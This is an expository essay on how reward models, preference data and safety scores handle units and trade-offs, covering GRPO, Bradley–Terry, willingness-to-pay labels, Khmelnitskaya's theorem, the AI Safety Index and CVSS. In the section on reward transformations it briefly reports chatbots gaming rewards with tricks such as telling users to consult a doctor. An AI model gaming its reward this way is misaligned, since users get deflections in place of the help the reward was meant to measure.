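Some training methods discard the size of the difference between rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) collects several responses to a prompt, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that with two responses, rewards of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do rewards of 0 and 2. Analysts lose the same information when they standardize each rater's scores. In GRPO, two responses that differ only by a comma can affect the chatbot's training as much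 as two that differ in whether they recommend a fatal dose. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) finds that subtracting the average without dividing gives an objective close to the usual one.

### Trade-offs between prompts

The formula for the ideal result treats each prompt separately, but a real network cannot always improve every answer at once. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, followed 100 test comparisons while training a chatbot with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from choices without a separate reward model. The average error fell, but for 27% of the comparisons it ended higher than it began. Training had traded worse results on some prompts for better results on others, although the data contained no information about which prompts mattered more.

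No method can reliably weigh a better response to one prompt against a worse response to another using only choices between responses. Suppose two chatbots differ only on two prompts, with the first chatbot better on one and the second better on the other. Two developers agree on which response to each prompt is better, but they prefer different chatbots because each cares more about a different prompt. Labelers would produce the same data whichever developer's preferences they followed. An algorithm that uses only this data must therefore select the same chatbot for both developers, so one developer gets the chatbot they like less.

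The proof treats each choice as a plain fact about which response is better. A defender of Bradley–Terry could reply that real choices are noisy, and that we can infer the strength of preferences from the noise. But the share of people who prefer a response reflects how easy the difference is to see, which can differ from how much it matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of two pairs of responses. In the first, the only difference is an obvious spelling error. In the second, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better response in both pairs, so Bradley–Terry assigns both improvements about the same size.

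Other indirect signs of strength have the same weakness. Kaufmann and colleagues use response times, since people often answer faster when their preference is stronger, and they rank these times within each labeler because some people are quicker than others. In their simulations, this method matched Bradley–Terry's accuracy with 61% to 83% as much data. But a labeler can spot a spelling error in a second and may need a minute to find a wrong dose, so a fast answer is poor evidence that an improvement is important.

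Whitfill and Slocum also work out what would be enough. If a developer's preferences among chatbots meet conditions like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, a sum of values over prompts represents them, and the admissible recodings are

r(x, y) → a · r(x, y) + b(x), with a > 0.

Each prompt can have its own zero, but all prompts must share a unit. This matches the case in Sen's framework where people have a common unit and separate zeros, and comparisons of totals remain meaningful for the same reason.

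In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove the stronger result that even unlimited, error-free choices cannot guarantee a chatbot close to the best available. Suppose a chatbot must use one strategy for three prompts. A careful strategy is worth 0.9 on each, totalling 2.7. A quick strategy is worth 1, 1 and 0, and a third is worth 0, 0 and 1. The usual training method in effect gives a strategy one point for each rival it beats on each prompt. The quick strategy gets 4 points and the careful one gets 3, so training selects the quick strategy although its total value is only 2. In the worst case, the shortfall grows at least in proportion to the square root of the number of strategies. Zhao and colleagues think this is why training on choices tends to suppress habits such as backtracking, which rarely produce the best answer to an easy question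 but prevent failures on hard ones.

### Asking what an improvement is worth

To measure how much better one response is than another, Whitfill and Slocum propose asking labelers to pick the better one and then state the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. In their example, one chatbot wins on two of three prompts, with improvements worth $0.20 each. On the third, the other chatbot corrects a medical error, and labelers value the correction at $100. Adding up the payments favors the second chatbot, even though the first wins more often.

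Whitfill and Slocum hired five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, and collected more than 25,000 judgments on conversations from existing datasets. For some judgments, the labelers valued improvements relative to a reference improvement instead of in money. They reported that naming an amount made each comparison only 6% to 10% slower. The amounts look sensible in the published examples. One labeler valued getting a full answer about data structures instead of an error code at 6.34, and getting a slightly more informative explanation of the term "nuclear family" at 0.13.

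A model trained on the payments predicted new payments with 55.92% less squared error than a model trained only on the choices. This shows that the payments follow a pattern and that Bradley–Terry gaps are a poor substitute for them. It does not show that payments measure value, since a model trained on any consistent habit of the labelers would predict that habit better than a model trained only on the choices would. Whitfill and Slocum also argue against Bradley–Terry because the payments do not follow a logistic distribution. This argument seems mistaken, because the logistic assumption is about noise in judgments of a given pair and allows the true gaps to have any distribution across pairs.

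In their simplest and most informative training experiment, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of chatbots that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could judge each chatbot as a whole. Training on payments selected the chatbot that the labeler preferred overall in 90.27% of 401 cases, compared with 83.29% for training on choices. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67% and 33.33%. This experiment tests addition directly, because it compares a sum of separate judgments with a judgment of the whole. Crime researchers rarely had as good a test. The result may somewhat overstate the advantage of payments, though, because Whitfill and Slocum tried several designs in pilot studies and expanded the one that looked promising.

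In a second experiment, an existing reward model supplied the preferences, and training used either the exact gaps between its rewards or only their direction. Training on the gaps raised the average reward 50% more than training on direction, and did better after 2,000 steps than training on direction did after 14,000. The gaps would therefore be worth collecting even if they were much more expensive. But the experiment used exact gaps, and people's payments would measure them inexactly.

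The third experiment used the real payments to train a seven-billion-parameter model.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
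| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The results match Whitfill and Slocum's prediction of gains on important pairs and losses on matters of style, but they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The differences are small, several of the figures are close to chance, and there are no error bars. The results also depend heavily on the penalty, β. With β at 0.01 instead of 0.1, the payment-weighted figures were 47.2% and 75.6%, and with β at 0.25 they were 22.8% and 28.2%.

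### Whether money provides a common unit

The labelers stated what they would pay but never paid it, though Whitfill and Slocum cite a meta-analysis in which stated and real payments did not differ greatly. If everyone overstated every payment by the same factor, only the unit would change. The danger is that people exaggerate more for some improvements than for others, for instance by naming a high price for safety because it sounds responsible. People's stated priorities can differ from what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 AI responses and found that the priorities people had stated beforehand predicted little about which concrete features raised their ratings. However, those priorities were general, and a price for one particular improvement is probably closer to an actual choice.

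The method also assumes that a dollar is always worth the same to a labeler. Suppose a labeler has $100 to spend and values money by its logarithm. Paying $10 lowers her utility by log(100/90), or 0.105, and paying $50 lowers it by log(100/50), or 0.693. If those are the most she would pay for two improvements, the second is worth 6.6 times as much to her as the first, although its price is only 5 times as high. The distortion is negligible for small payments and largest for grave errors, where no labeler could pay what preventing a death is worth. It is also unclear whose values the payments express. Whitfill and Slocum want to satisfy the developer, but the labeler names the price, and bad medical advice would injure someone who is neither.

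The most serious problem is how they combine the labelers. They divide each labeler's payments by that labeler's standard deviation, citing their result that multiplying all values by a constant changes nothing. But that result requires the same constant for all prompts, and here the constant varies by labeler. Each comparison in the training data came from a single labeler, so using different constants changes the trade-offs between prompts. Suppose one labeler values two medical corrections at $10 and $50, and another values two stylistic changes at $0.10 and $0.50. After the division, both labelers' values are 0.5 and 2.5, so the medical corrections count no more than the stylistic changes. As with rating forms, the division would be reasonable if each labeler received a large random sample of prompts, but the justification would then be random assignment, not the theorem.

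Five people is also a small sample, and they agreed only about 67% of the time on a small shared set of comparisons. Even so, the proposal is designed to collect the kind of information that trade-offs require, and its simplest experiment suggests that labelers can supply some of it.

### Graded comparisons

An easier way to ask about strength is to let labelers say that a response is "slightly better", "better" or "significantly better". Developers have fitted reward models to such grades by modifying the Bradley–Terry method with numbers they chose themselves. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions. Llama 2's developers required larger reward gaps for stronger preferences, with margins such as 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four grades. A second version multiplies the penalty for an error by 3, 2 or 1, and a third treats the grades as probabilities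 such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. All three assign a spacing to ordered labels, much as an analyst does when coding answers on a form from 1 to 5.

Afsharrad and colleagues apply the threshold model to the reward gap instead. Number the grades from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better). The probability of a grade at or below k is

1 / (1 + exp(r₁ − r₂ − ζₖ)),

where ζₖ is the reward gap at the boundary above grade k. Software learns the boundaries along with the rewards, so the step from "slightly better" to "better" can be smaller or larger than the next one.

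The researchers trained three language models on two datasets and tested the resulting reward models on two benchmarks, which gave 12 comparisons of average scores. The version of the new method with symmetric boundaries, in which "better" and "worse" require equally large gaps, scored highest in 7, one of the older methods in 4, and another version of the new method in 1. The new method's advantage is modest at picking the better response but much clearer at predicting grades. On 448 new comparisons, the symmetric version predicted the exact grade 29.7% of the time and came within one grade 72.5% of the time. After the researchers fitted boundaries to the older methods' finished reward models, the best results from those methods were 16.1% for exact grades and 48.7% within one grade, both from models that used margins. Their best result within two grades was 78.1%, from models that used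 probabilities, compared with 92.9% for the new method.

Afsharrad and colleagues also report that the new model's errors were 87% less severe than those of a standard Bradley–Terry model. When the standard model scored the wrong response higher, that response's reward was too high by 3.83 on average, compared with 0.50 for the new model. This result is harder to interpret because the two models may have different units. The new method includes a term that keeps the boundaries small, which can shrink all of its rewards. Dividing each model's average error by its average gap when it is right would have been a fairer comparison. The new model also made fewer errors, 282 against 433, and this count does not depend on the unit.

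Learning the boundaries removes an arbitrary choice, but it doesn't create a common unit across prompts. The method uses the same boundaries for every prompt, so it assumes that "significantly better" means the same gap for a poem as for a medical question. If two responses are identical except for a spelling error in one, a labeler could easily call the other significantly better, because the judgment is relative to that pair.

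### Adding a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward

Developers often fit separate reward models for different qualities and train on the sum. The arbitrary constants cancel when developers compare responses to the same prompt, but the units do not. A sum of Bradley–Terry rewards therefore gives more weight to whichever quality people judge more consistently. Suppose one response is more helpful and another is more harmless, and 73% of labelers agree with each judgment. Both gaps are 1, so the responses tie. If the developers then hire more careful labelers for helpfulness, and 88% of them agree, the helpfulness gap becomes 2 and the more helpful response wins, even though nobody has changed their mind about how much helpfulness matters.

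A weighted sum can correct this on average, but it still lets a very high reward for one quality make up for a low reward for the other. Wang and colleagues give an example in which each response competes against one reference response for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. Response 1 beats each reference 90% of the time. Response 0 beats one reference 99% of the time and the other only 45%. The odds multiply to 9 × 9 = 81 for response 1 and 99 × 45/55 = 81 for response 0, so their summed rewards are equal. Most people would choose response 1, which is good in both respects.

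They suggest transforming each reward before adding it. The transformed reward is

u(x, y) = log [1 / (1 + exp(r_ref(x) − r(x, y)))],

where r_ref(x) is the reward of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the logarithm of the probability that a labeler prefers the response to the reference. Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so the sum for response 1 represents 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the sum for response 0 represents 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.45. If "good" means better than the reference, these are the probabilities that a response is good in both respects.

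The transformation also limits the reward for improving a response that is already good. When β is 1, raising a response's chance of beating the reference from 99% to 99.9% multiplies its probability by about 10 if the chatbot trains on raw rewards, but by only 1.01 if it trains on transformed ones. In experiments with one reward at a time, Wang and colleagues found that chatbots trained on the transformed reward relied less on tricks such as telling users to consult a doctor or therapist. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) likewise recommends transforming the rewards individually before adding them, so that training focuses on qualities that are still unsatisfactory.

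The transformed sum has an advantage as a measurement. Researchers can directly observe the share of labelers who prefer a response to a reference, and that share does not depend on whether the noise is logistic or normal. Subtracting the reference's reward also removes the arbitrary constant C(x), which would otherwise affect the result of a curved transformation, though not of a plain difference. When Wang and colleagues applied the curve without subtracting a reference, the chatbot did worse than with raw rewards.

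But the method depends on its own assumptions. Multiplying the probabilities is correct only if judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent for a given response. They may not be, since a labeler who notices a dangerous instruction is likely to call the response both harmful and unhelpful. The developers must also choose the references, which take the place of weights. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that". For helpfulness, no stock reply would work, so they estimated the quality of the starting model's better responses to each prompt. When they combined the two qualities, they lowered the standard to make it achievable. The probability of beating the reference still doesn't show whether an improvement is important or only obvious.

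In their experiments, chatbots trained on the transformed sum improved on the starting model in both qualities more often than those trained on the best weighted sum of raw rewards. The test counted a response as a success only if it was above the starting model's median for both qualities, which is close to what the transformation is designed to achieve. The result is therefore good evidence that the method works as designed, but not that every developer should want what it was designed for.

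### What a weight means after standardizing

When rewards from different sources are added, the one with the larger variance can dominate the sum. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) describes this problem in training an image generator on a Bradley–Terry reward together with a checklist of items scored 0 or 1. It used the method of Liu and colleagues, who standardize each reward within a prompt before adding, instead of standardizing the total as GRPO does. With their method, a response that beats its rival on two rewards gets twice the advantage of one that beats it on a single reward. GRPO would give both the same advantage. Liu and colleagues found that their method consistently worked better than GRPO in experiments on tool use, mathematics and coding.

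Standardizing changes what the weights mean, however, so rewards trade off at rates the developer has not chosen. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that one point of a reward with weight w and standard deviation σ counts w/σ. Suppose helpfulness and harmlessness have equal weights, and their standard deviations on some prompt are 2 and 0.5. A point of harmlessness then counts four times as much as a point of helpfulness. On another prompt, where the responses differ more in harmlessness, it might count half as much.

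If accurate responses also tend to be well formatted, adding the accuracy and formatting rewards counts their shared variation twice. Whether this is an error depends on what the weights are for. If the weights set how many points of one reward are worth a point of another, the developer can add the raw rewards and ignore the correlation. If they set how much each quality should count apart from what it shares with the others, the overlap needs a correction. Olaleye and colleagues tested a correction that removes the correlation before adding the rewards. They prove that with weights of 1 and 0.3, it gives the reward weighted 0.3 a negative weight once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In one of their mathematics experiments, the correlation between accuracy and formatting reached about 0.98. The chatbot then learned to format its answers badly, and its formatting reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

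## Combining several criteria into one score

Many organizations score AI systems on criteria such as honesty, privacy and resistance to misuse, and then publish one overall number. Formally, this resembles adding ratings across people, with a criterion in place of each person, but criteria usually have less in common than two people's gains do. A harmful answer and a day's delay in fixing a fault are not amounts of the same thing, so someone has to decide how many days of delay are as bad as one harmful answer. Developers who add a helpfulness reward to a harmlessness reward face the same problem.

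### Weights as rates of exchange

A weight expresses a decision about how much each criterion counts in the combined score. Suppose an evaluator compares two chatbots by adding each one's number of harmful answers to its repair time, giving both criteria a weight of 1. A lower total is better.

| Chatbot | Harmful answers per 1,000 prompts | Days to fix a reported fault | Total, time in days | Total, time in weeks |
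|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 4 | 10 | 14 | 5.4 |
| K | 6 | 5 | 11 | 6.7 |

K scores better when the evaluator records time in days, and J scores better when she records it in weeks. One day of delay counts as much as one more harmful answer per 1,000 prompts when time is in days, but it takes a whole week of delay to count that much when time is in weeks. To keep her original judgment after switching to weeks, she has to raise the weight on time from 1 to 7.

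In general, let the total be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. If the first score changes by Δx₁ and the second by Δx₂, the total stays the same when w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ = 0, which rearranges to

−Δx₂ / Δx₁ = w₁ / w₂.

The ratio w₁/w₂ is therefore a rate of exchange, the number of units of the second criterion that make up for one unit of the first. Multiplying the second criterion's scores by c requires dividing w₂ by c to keep the same rate. As with sums across people, moving a criterion's zero does not affect comparisons between systems if every system has a score on that criterion.

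The weight of one criterion relative to another has no meaning until someone has fixed the units of both. If a committee gives privacy "40% of the score" without defining a point of privacy, it has not said how much privacy matters. A survey question about whether privacy is more important than honesty has the same problem. A better question would be how many extra days of delay people would accept to prevent one harmful answer per 1,000 prompts.

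### Khmelnitskaya's impossibility theorem

Rates of exchange are especially hard to justify when the criteria have different types of scale. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of welfare. Pleasure might have a ratio scale, preference satisfaction an interval scale, and the contemplation of beauty only an ordinal scale. An evaluator could treat all three as ordinal, which discards information, or invent distances for beauty, which is arbitrary.

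A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya suggests that no good method exists. If the criteria fall into groups that nobody can compare with one another, any overall ranking that meets a few reasonable conditions must ignore all but one group.

For the formal version, take a set of at least three options and n criteria, and let uᵢ(x) be option x's score on criterion i. A rule takes the whole list of score functions, U = (u₁, …, uₙ), and returns a complete and transitive ranking of the options. Divide the criteria into two or more groups. Each group has an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, with or without comparisons between the criteria inside it. (An interval group may also have just a common unit.) Hedden and Nebel prove that no rule meets all of these conditions:

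1. **Unrestricted domain.** The rule gives a ranking for every possible U.
2. **Pareto indifference.** If uᵢ(x) = uᵢ(y) for every i, then x and y rank equally.
3. **Independence.** The ranking of x and y depends only on the scores of x and y.
4. **Weak Pareto.** If uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(y) for every i, then x ranks above y.
5. **Continuity.** If x ranks above y, it still does after any small enough change in their scores.
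6. **Invariance.** The ranking stays the same when each group's scores undergo an admissible recoding, chosen separately for each group.
7. **No dictatorial group.** No single group's scores settle every comparison, including ties.

To see the core of the proof with two criteria, let (0, 0) be a baseline and (1, −1) an option one point better on honesty and one point worse on privacy. Suppose (1, −1) ranks above the baseline. Every type of scale allows multiplication by a positive number, so by invariance (a, −b) also ranks above the baseline for all positive a and b. A gain of 0.001 in honesty therefore outweighs a loss of 1,000 in privacy. Now let a shrink to zero. By continuity, (0, −b) cannot rank below the baseline. If (0, −b) ranked above the baseline, then by continuity it would also rank above an option slightly better than the baseline on both criteria, which weak Pareto forbids.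 So (0, −b) must tie with the baseline, which means that a loss of privacy alone, of any size, does not lower an option's rank.

If the baseline ranks above (1, −1) instead, honesty is irrelevant by the same reasoning. The baseline and (1, −1) cannot tie, because then (2, −1) and (1, −2) would both tie with the baseline even though the first is better on both criteria.

The obstacle in this argument is the lack of comparisons between groups, not a difference in scale type. Two ratio scales lead to the same result if nobody can compare them. However, mixing scale types makes comparisons between groups harder to find.

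### Ways around the theorem

Hedden and Nebel consider dropping each of the theorem's assumptions in turn. A rule that ranks one option above another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion avoids the theorem's conclusion, but it leaves many pairs unranked. Majority voting among the criteria also avoids it, but can produce cycles. Hedden and Nebel are inclined to think that comparisons such as "more democratic" have neither gaps nor cycles. A rule could also name only a winner, but a term like "safer" needs a ranking because it also applies to systems that did not win.

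Weak Pareto seems to fail for criteria with an ideal amount, such as a chatbot's caution, where too much is as bad as too little. Hedden and Nebel would keep Weak Pareto and redefine the criterion as closeness to that amount.

They also doubt that criteria can be compared directly, since it seems nonsensical to ask whether someone is more courageous than honest. This is a good objection to comparing levels, but a weaker one to making trade-offs, because we can judge that a serious lie is worse than being a minute late without deciding whether anyone is more honest than punctual.

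Dropping continuity permits lexical priority, in which one criterion decides and the others only break ties. It also permits subtler rules, such as comparing the lowest score in an ordinal group, then the total of an interval group, then the second-lowest score in the ordinal group, and so on, so that neither group always prevails. But the first step of the proof above did not use continuity, so a gain of 0.001 on one criterion can still outweigh a loss of 1,000 on another. Hedden and Nebel find such consequences too extreme for most concepts.

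Another option is to let facts other than the scores affect the ranking. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that equality might deserve more weight when someone falls below a minimum standard of living. Michael Morreau suggested that simplicity might matter more for theories in physics than in ecology. Hedden and Nebel reply that the number of people below the minimum is itself a further criterion, and that if simplicity matters more in physics, some deeper criterion should explain why. This reply is persuasive for Hurley's example, but for Morreau's it assumes that a deeper criterion can be found without identifying one.

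They prefer to reject invariance, using the distinction Morreau and Weymark drew for well-being between a change of unit and a real change. If the evaluator of chatbots J and K switches from days to weeks, the repair times go from 10 and 5 to about 1.4 and 0.7, and the ranking should not change. But suppose both companies really become seven times faster, so that repairs take about 1.4 and 0.7 days. The numbers are the same, yet J should now come first, because delay has become a minor problem and K still gives more harmful answers. Invariance is meant to keep the ranking fixed when only the unit changes, but it also keeps the ranking fixed when the repairs really get faster.

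Hedden and Nebel therefore apply rules to degrees themselves, such as ten days, instead of to numbers, as Nebel did for well-being. Invariance then becomes the much stronger claim that certain real changes can never affect the ranking, and they see little reason to accept it in general. Without it, many rules meet all the other conditions. As an example, they choose a numbering for an ordinal criterion, a reference difference for an interval criterion and a reference amount for a ratio criterion, and then add up the results. They do not claim that this rule is attractive.

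They acknowledge other defenses of invariance. For example, if nobody could tell apart two situations that differ only by such a change, nobody could know which ranking was right. This is not a serious worry for repair times, since people can tell a day from a week. It is more serious for a criterion that has only an order, because the chosen numbering implies distances between positions that the criterion itself may lack.

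Hedden and Nebel's argument refutes the claim that overall safety cannot exist, but it does not help a safety team decide how to weigh one criterion against another. The team still needs evidence about trade-offs, such as how much delay people consider as bad as one harmful answer.

### What each rule demands

When scores are added, a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is called compensation, and whether it is acceptable depends on the criteria. Accuracy can make up for a chatbot's slowness, but few people would accept a chatbot that helps users build bombs because its privacy protections are excellent. Common rules for combining scores differ in how much compensation they allow and in the properties the scores must have.

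Suppose three chatbots have scores out of 10 for honesty, privacy and resistance to misuse. J has 9, 9 and 2; K has 6, 6 and 6; and L has 10, 5 and 4.

| Rule | What the scores must record | Compensation | Condition of the theorem it gives up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Intervals on each criterion, and rates of exchange between them | Unlimited, at a constant rate | Invariance | J first (20, 18, 19) |
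| Product or geometric mean | A true zero on each criterion, and only positive scores | Yes, but harder the lower a score is | Unrestricted domain | K first (162, 216, 200) |
| Minimum | One order shared by all criteria | None | Invariance | K first (2, 6, 4) |
| Veto below 3 | An order on each criterion, and a line on it | None for a score below the line | Invariance | J excluded |
| Lexical priority, honesty first | An order on each criterion | None for a worse score on an earlier criterion | Continuity | L first |
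| Profile, reported unsummed | An order on each criterion | Left to the reader | Completeness | No ranking |

Multiplying scores, like multiplying people's well-being, lets each criterion have its own unit. Weights become exponents, which set how many percent of one criterion make up for one percent of another, and this doesn't depend on the units either. But the product is very sensitive to where zero is placed. Adding 10 to every score gives products of 4,332, 4,096 and 4,200, which moves J from last place to first. A geometric mean of 1-to-10 ratings is therefore no safer than an ordinary mean, unless there is good reason to think that zero on the form means none of the attribute.

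Comparing chatbots by their minimum score requires that a 6 for honesty is as good as a 6 for resistance to misuse, even though it involves no arithmetic. If a stricter judge gave K a 3 for honesty and left the other scores alone, the order of the chatbots on honesty would be the same, but L would now have the highest minimum (4 against 3).

A veto rejects any system that falls below a cutoff on a single criterion, so it requires no comparison across criteria. Renumbering the categories doesn't change the result if the cutoff is renumbered too, so a rule like "no worse than category 3" works on an ordinary rating form. But a veto only sorts systems into acceptable and unacceptable, so evaluators usually need a second rule for those that pass. Someone also has to justify each cutoff, since a system just below it fails however well it does on the other criteria.

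Lexical priority also needs only an order on each criterion. Its weakness is that a small difference on the first criterion overrides any difference on later ones. L beats J because it scores one point higher on honesty, even though it scores four points lower on privacy. If the scores have several decimal places, exact ties almost never occur, so the later criteria almost never affect the result. Grouping scores on the first criterion into a few broad categories helps, but the result then depends on where the categories begin.

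Reporting the profile, with a separate score for each criterion, makes the fewest assumptions. It gives no overall ranking, so a reader choosing a chatbot must still make the trade-offs. This is useful if readers reasonably want different things, though it is a drawback for those who know less than the evaluator.

### Severity times likelihood

Risk assessments often multiply an incident's severity by its probability. Suppose a team rates severity from 1 to 5. An incident with severity 5 and a probability of 0.1 scores 0.5, and one with severity 2 and a probability of 0.3 scores 0.6, so the milder incident gets priority. If the team codes the top category as 10 instead of 5, the first incident scores 1.0 and gets priority instead.

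Equal steps between categories would not be enough to make the product meaningful. If the team numbers the same five categories from 0 to 4, the scores become 0.4 and 0.3, and the order reverses again. As with lotteries, an interval scale is enough only if the calculation includes every outcome, and the product leaves out the case where no incident occurs. Multiplying severity by probability is therefore sound if the scale has equal steps and uses 0 to mean that no incident occurs. A form whose lowest category is "minor harm, 1" meets this condition only if minor harm is one full step worse than no incident.

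Many teams also rate likelihood from 1 to 5 and multiply the two codes. An incident with severity 5 and likelihood 1 then scores 5, and one with severity 2 and likelihood 3 scores 6. If each step in likelihood stands for a tenfold increase in probability while severity rises in equal steps, the second incident is 40 times as serious as the first, although its score is only 1.2 times as high. If each step in severity also stands for a tenfold increase in harm, the first incident is 10 times as serious as the second. Both codes are then logarithms, so the team should add them instead of multiplying them.

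### Averages of an AI judge's scores

Suppose an audit puts a chatbot through many simulated conversations, and an AI judge scores each one from 1 to 10 for deception, flattery and cooperation with misuse, where 10 is worst. With C criteria, T conversations and scores s, the overall result is

(1/CT) Σ s,

where the sum covers every criterion in every conversation. This formula requires an interval scale for each criterion and a common unit across them. One step of flattery has to be as bad as one step of cooperation with misuse.

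Even for a single criterion, recoding can reverse the order of two averages, as it did for the two chatbots' incident ratings. Suppose J gets a 1 for deception in nine conversations and a 10 in the tenth, while K gets a 2 in all ten. K has the higher mean (2.0 against 1.9), but coding the top category as 12 instead of 10 raises J's mean to 2.1. To find out which chatbot is worse, an auditor would have to compare one serious deception with ten slight ones.

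Written instructions that describe what earns each score help to put different conversations in a common order, but they do not make the steps between scores equal, so they don't fully justify averaging the scores. An auditor could instead report, for each criterion, the share of conversations that scored 7 or more. Those shares do not depend on the size of those steps, although the auditor would need a reason for choosing 7.

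### Letter grades in the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies on six domains, which cover 37 indicators such as tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts read the evidence and give letter grades for the domains they know about. The institute converts the letters to numbers with the US grade-point system, in which A is 4.0, B is 3.0 and F is 0. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains:

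overall score = (1/6) Σ (average reviewer grade in each domain).

The table shows five of the companies.

| Company | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.66 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.88 |
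| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.65 |

The averages are meaningful only if the grades lie on an interval scale with a common unit across domains. The institute defends the grades by noting that reviewers apply absolute standards instead of ranking companies against each other. Morreau and Weymark explain that a grading scale needs an interpretation that specifies what merits each grade. Shared standards provide one, which supports the assumption that a C means much the same for every company. But they don't support the grade-point spacing, in which the step from F to D- is 0.7 and the step from D- to D is only 0.3.

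The spacing between grades hardly affects the ranking in this edition. With one exception, each company's six letters stochastically dominate those of the next company in the ranking, so their order would stay the same under any other numbers that rise with the grade, provided every domain uses the same numbers. The exception is Alibaba Cloud, which has the same letter as Z.ai in five domains and a better one in governance, but an overall score 0.01 lower, presumably because the letters omit fractions of a grade. Nobody outside the institute can run the same check on the first round of averaging, because the reviewers' individual grades are confidential.

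The ranking in the previous edition depended more on how grades were converted to numbers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), xAI scored 1.17 and Meta 1.10. Four of their six letter grades match. The remaining two are a C and an F for xAI, and a D+ and a D- for Meta. Both pairs add up to 2.0, so the companies tie on the published letters. xAI would be ahead if every step between adjacent grades were equal, while Meta would be ahead if an F counted as −1 instead of 0.

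The equal weights for the domains matter more than the spacing between letter grades. With equal weights, a company can make up for scoring one grade lower in existential safety by scoring one grade higher in information sharing, a domain that includes whether the company answered the institute's own survey. With the published grades, halving the weight of current harms would put xAI ahead of Z.ai, and raising it to more than 3.2 times the weight of each other domain would put Alibaba Cloud ahead of Meta. The institute deliberately sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so that reviewers can emphasize what they think is most critical. It acknowledges that this conflicts with consistency.

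Compensation also raises grades at the top of the table, where Anthropic has a C+ overall despite a D+ for existential safety. Under a minimum rule, Anthropic and OpenAI would get a D+, Google DeepMind a D, and the other six companies an F. The institute publishes every domain grade, so readers who reject compensation can apply that rule themselves.

### Software vulnerabilities and CVSS

Computer security has the longest-running dispute of this kind. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, known as CVSS, is a standard for rating how severe a flaw in software is, and FIRST is a nonprofit that supports security response teams. Under *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1*, an analyst puts the flaw into ordered categories for several features, and a formula turns these into a base score from 0 to 10. For a flaw whose effects stay within the component that contains it, the formula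 is

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)],
exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI,
base score = impact + exploitability.

The standard caps the result at 10, rounds it up to one decimal place, and gives 0 if there is no impact. C, I and A stand for losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and each is 0 for no loss, 0.22 for a low loss and 0.56 for a high loss. The other four letters represent how close the attacker must get, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs and whether a user has to help.

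The formula multiplies codes, which requires a true zero for each feature, and then adds impact to exploitability, which requires an exchange rate between them. A small change in the codes can reverse the ranking of two flaws. One flaw lets anyone on the internet read some confidential data, and scores 5.3. Another lets someone with an ordinary account on the machine read all of it, and scores 5.5. Both attacks are simple and need no help from a user. If the code for a high loss were 0.50 instead of 0.56, the second flaw would score 5.1 and rank below the first, although the code for "high" would still be far above the code for "low".

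Spring, Hatleback and colleagues (2021) object in *Time to Change the CVSS?* that the scoring equation has no formal or empirical justification. NIST (2022), the US standards agency, accepted that the equation has unintuitive features that its specification does not justify, and tested it against the judgment of the experts who maintain the standard. The equation's scores differed from the experts' by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. This is good evidence that the equation summarizes the experts' judgments, but it is not independent evidence that equal differences in their scores reflect equal differences in severity. The 0.2-point gap between the two flaws above is also smaller than the equation's largest error.

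Version 4.0 relies much more on order. According to the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023), its developers sorted about 15 million possible combinations of features into 270 sets, asked experts to compare combinations that represented the sets, and calculated a ranking of the sets from least to most severe. The experts judged whole combinations, so the ranking does not depend on codes for the separate features. This method resembles conjoint measurement, in which a ranking of combinations shows how much of one factor outweighs another. The scores from 0 to 10 still add distances to the ranking, so averaging scores across a company's products, or summing them over all its flaws, needs further justification.

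The guide also states that the base score measures severity, not risk. TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced* reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University think too many organizations use base scores to decide how much risk a flaw poses to them. An organization that multiplied a base score by the chance of an attack would also run into the problem of the zero.

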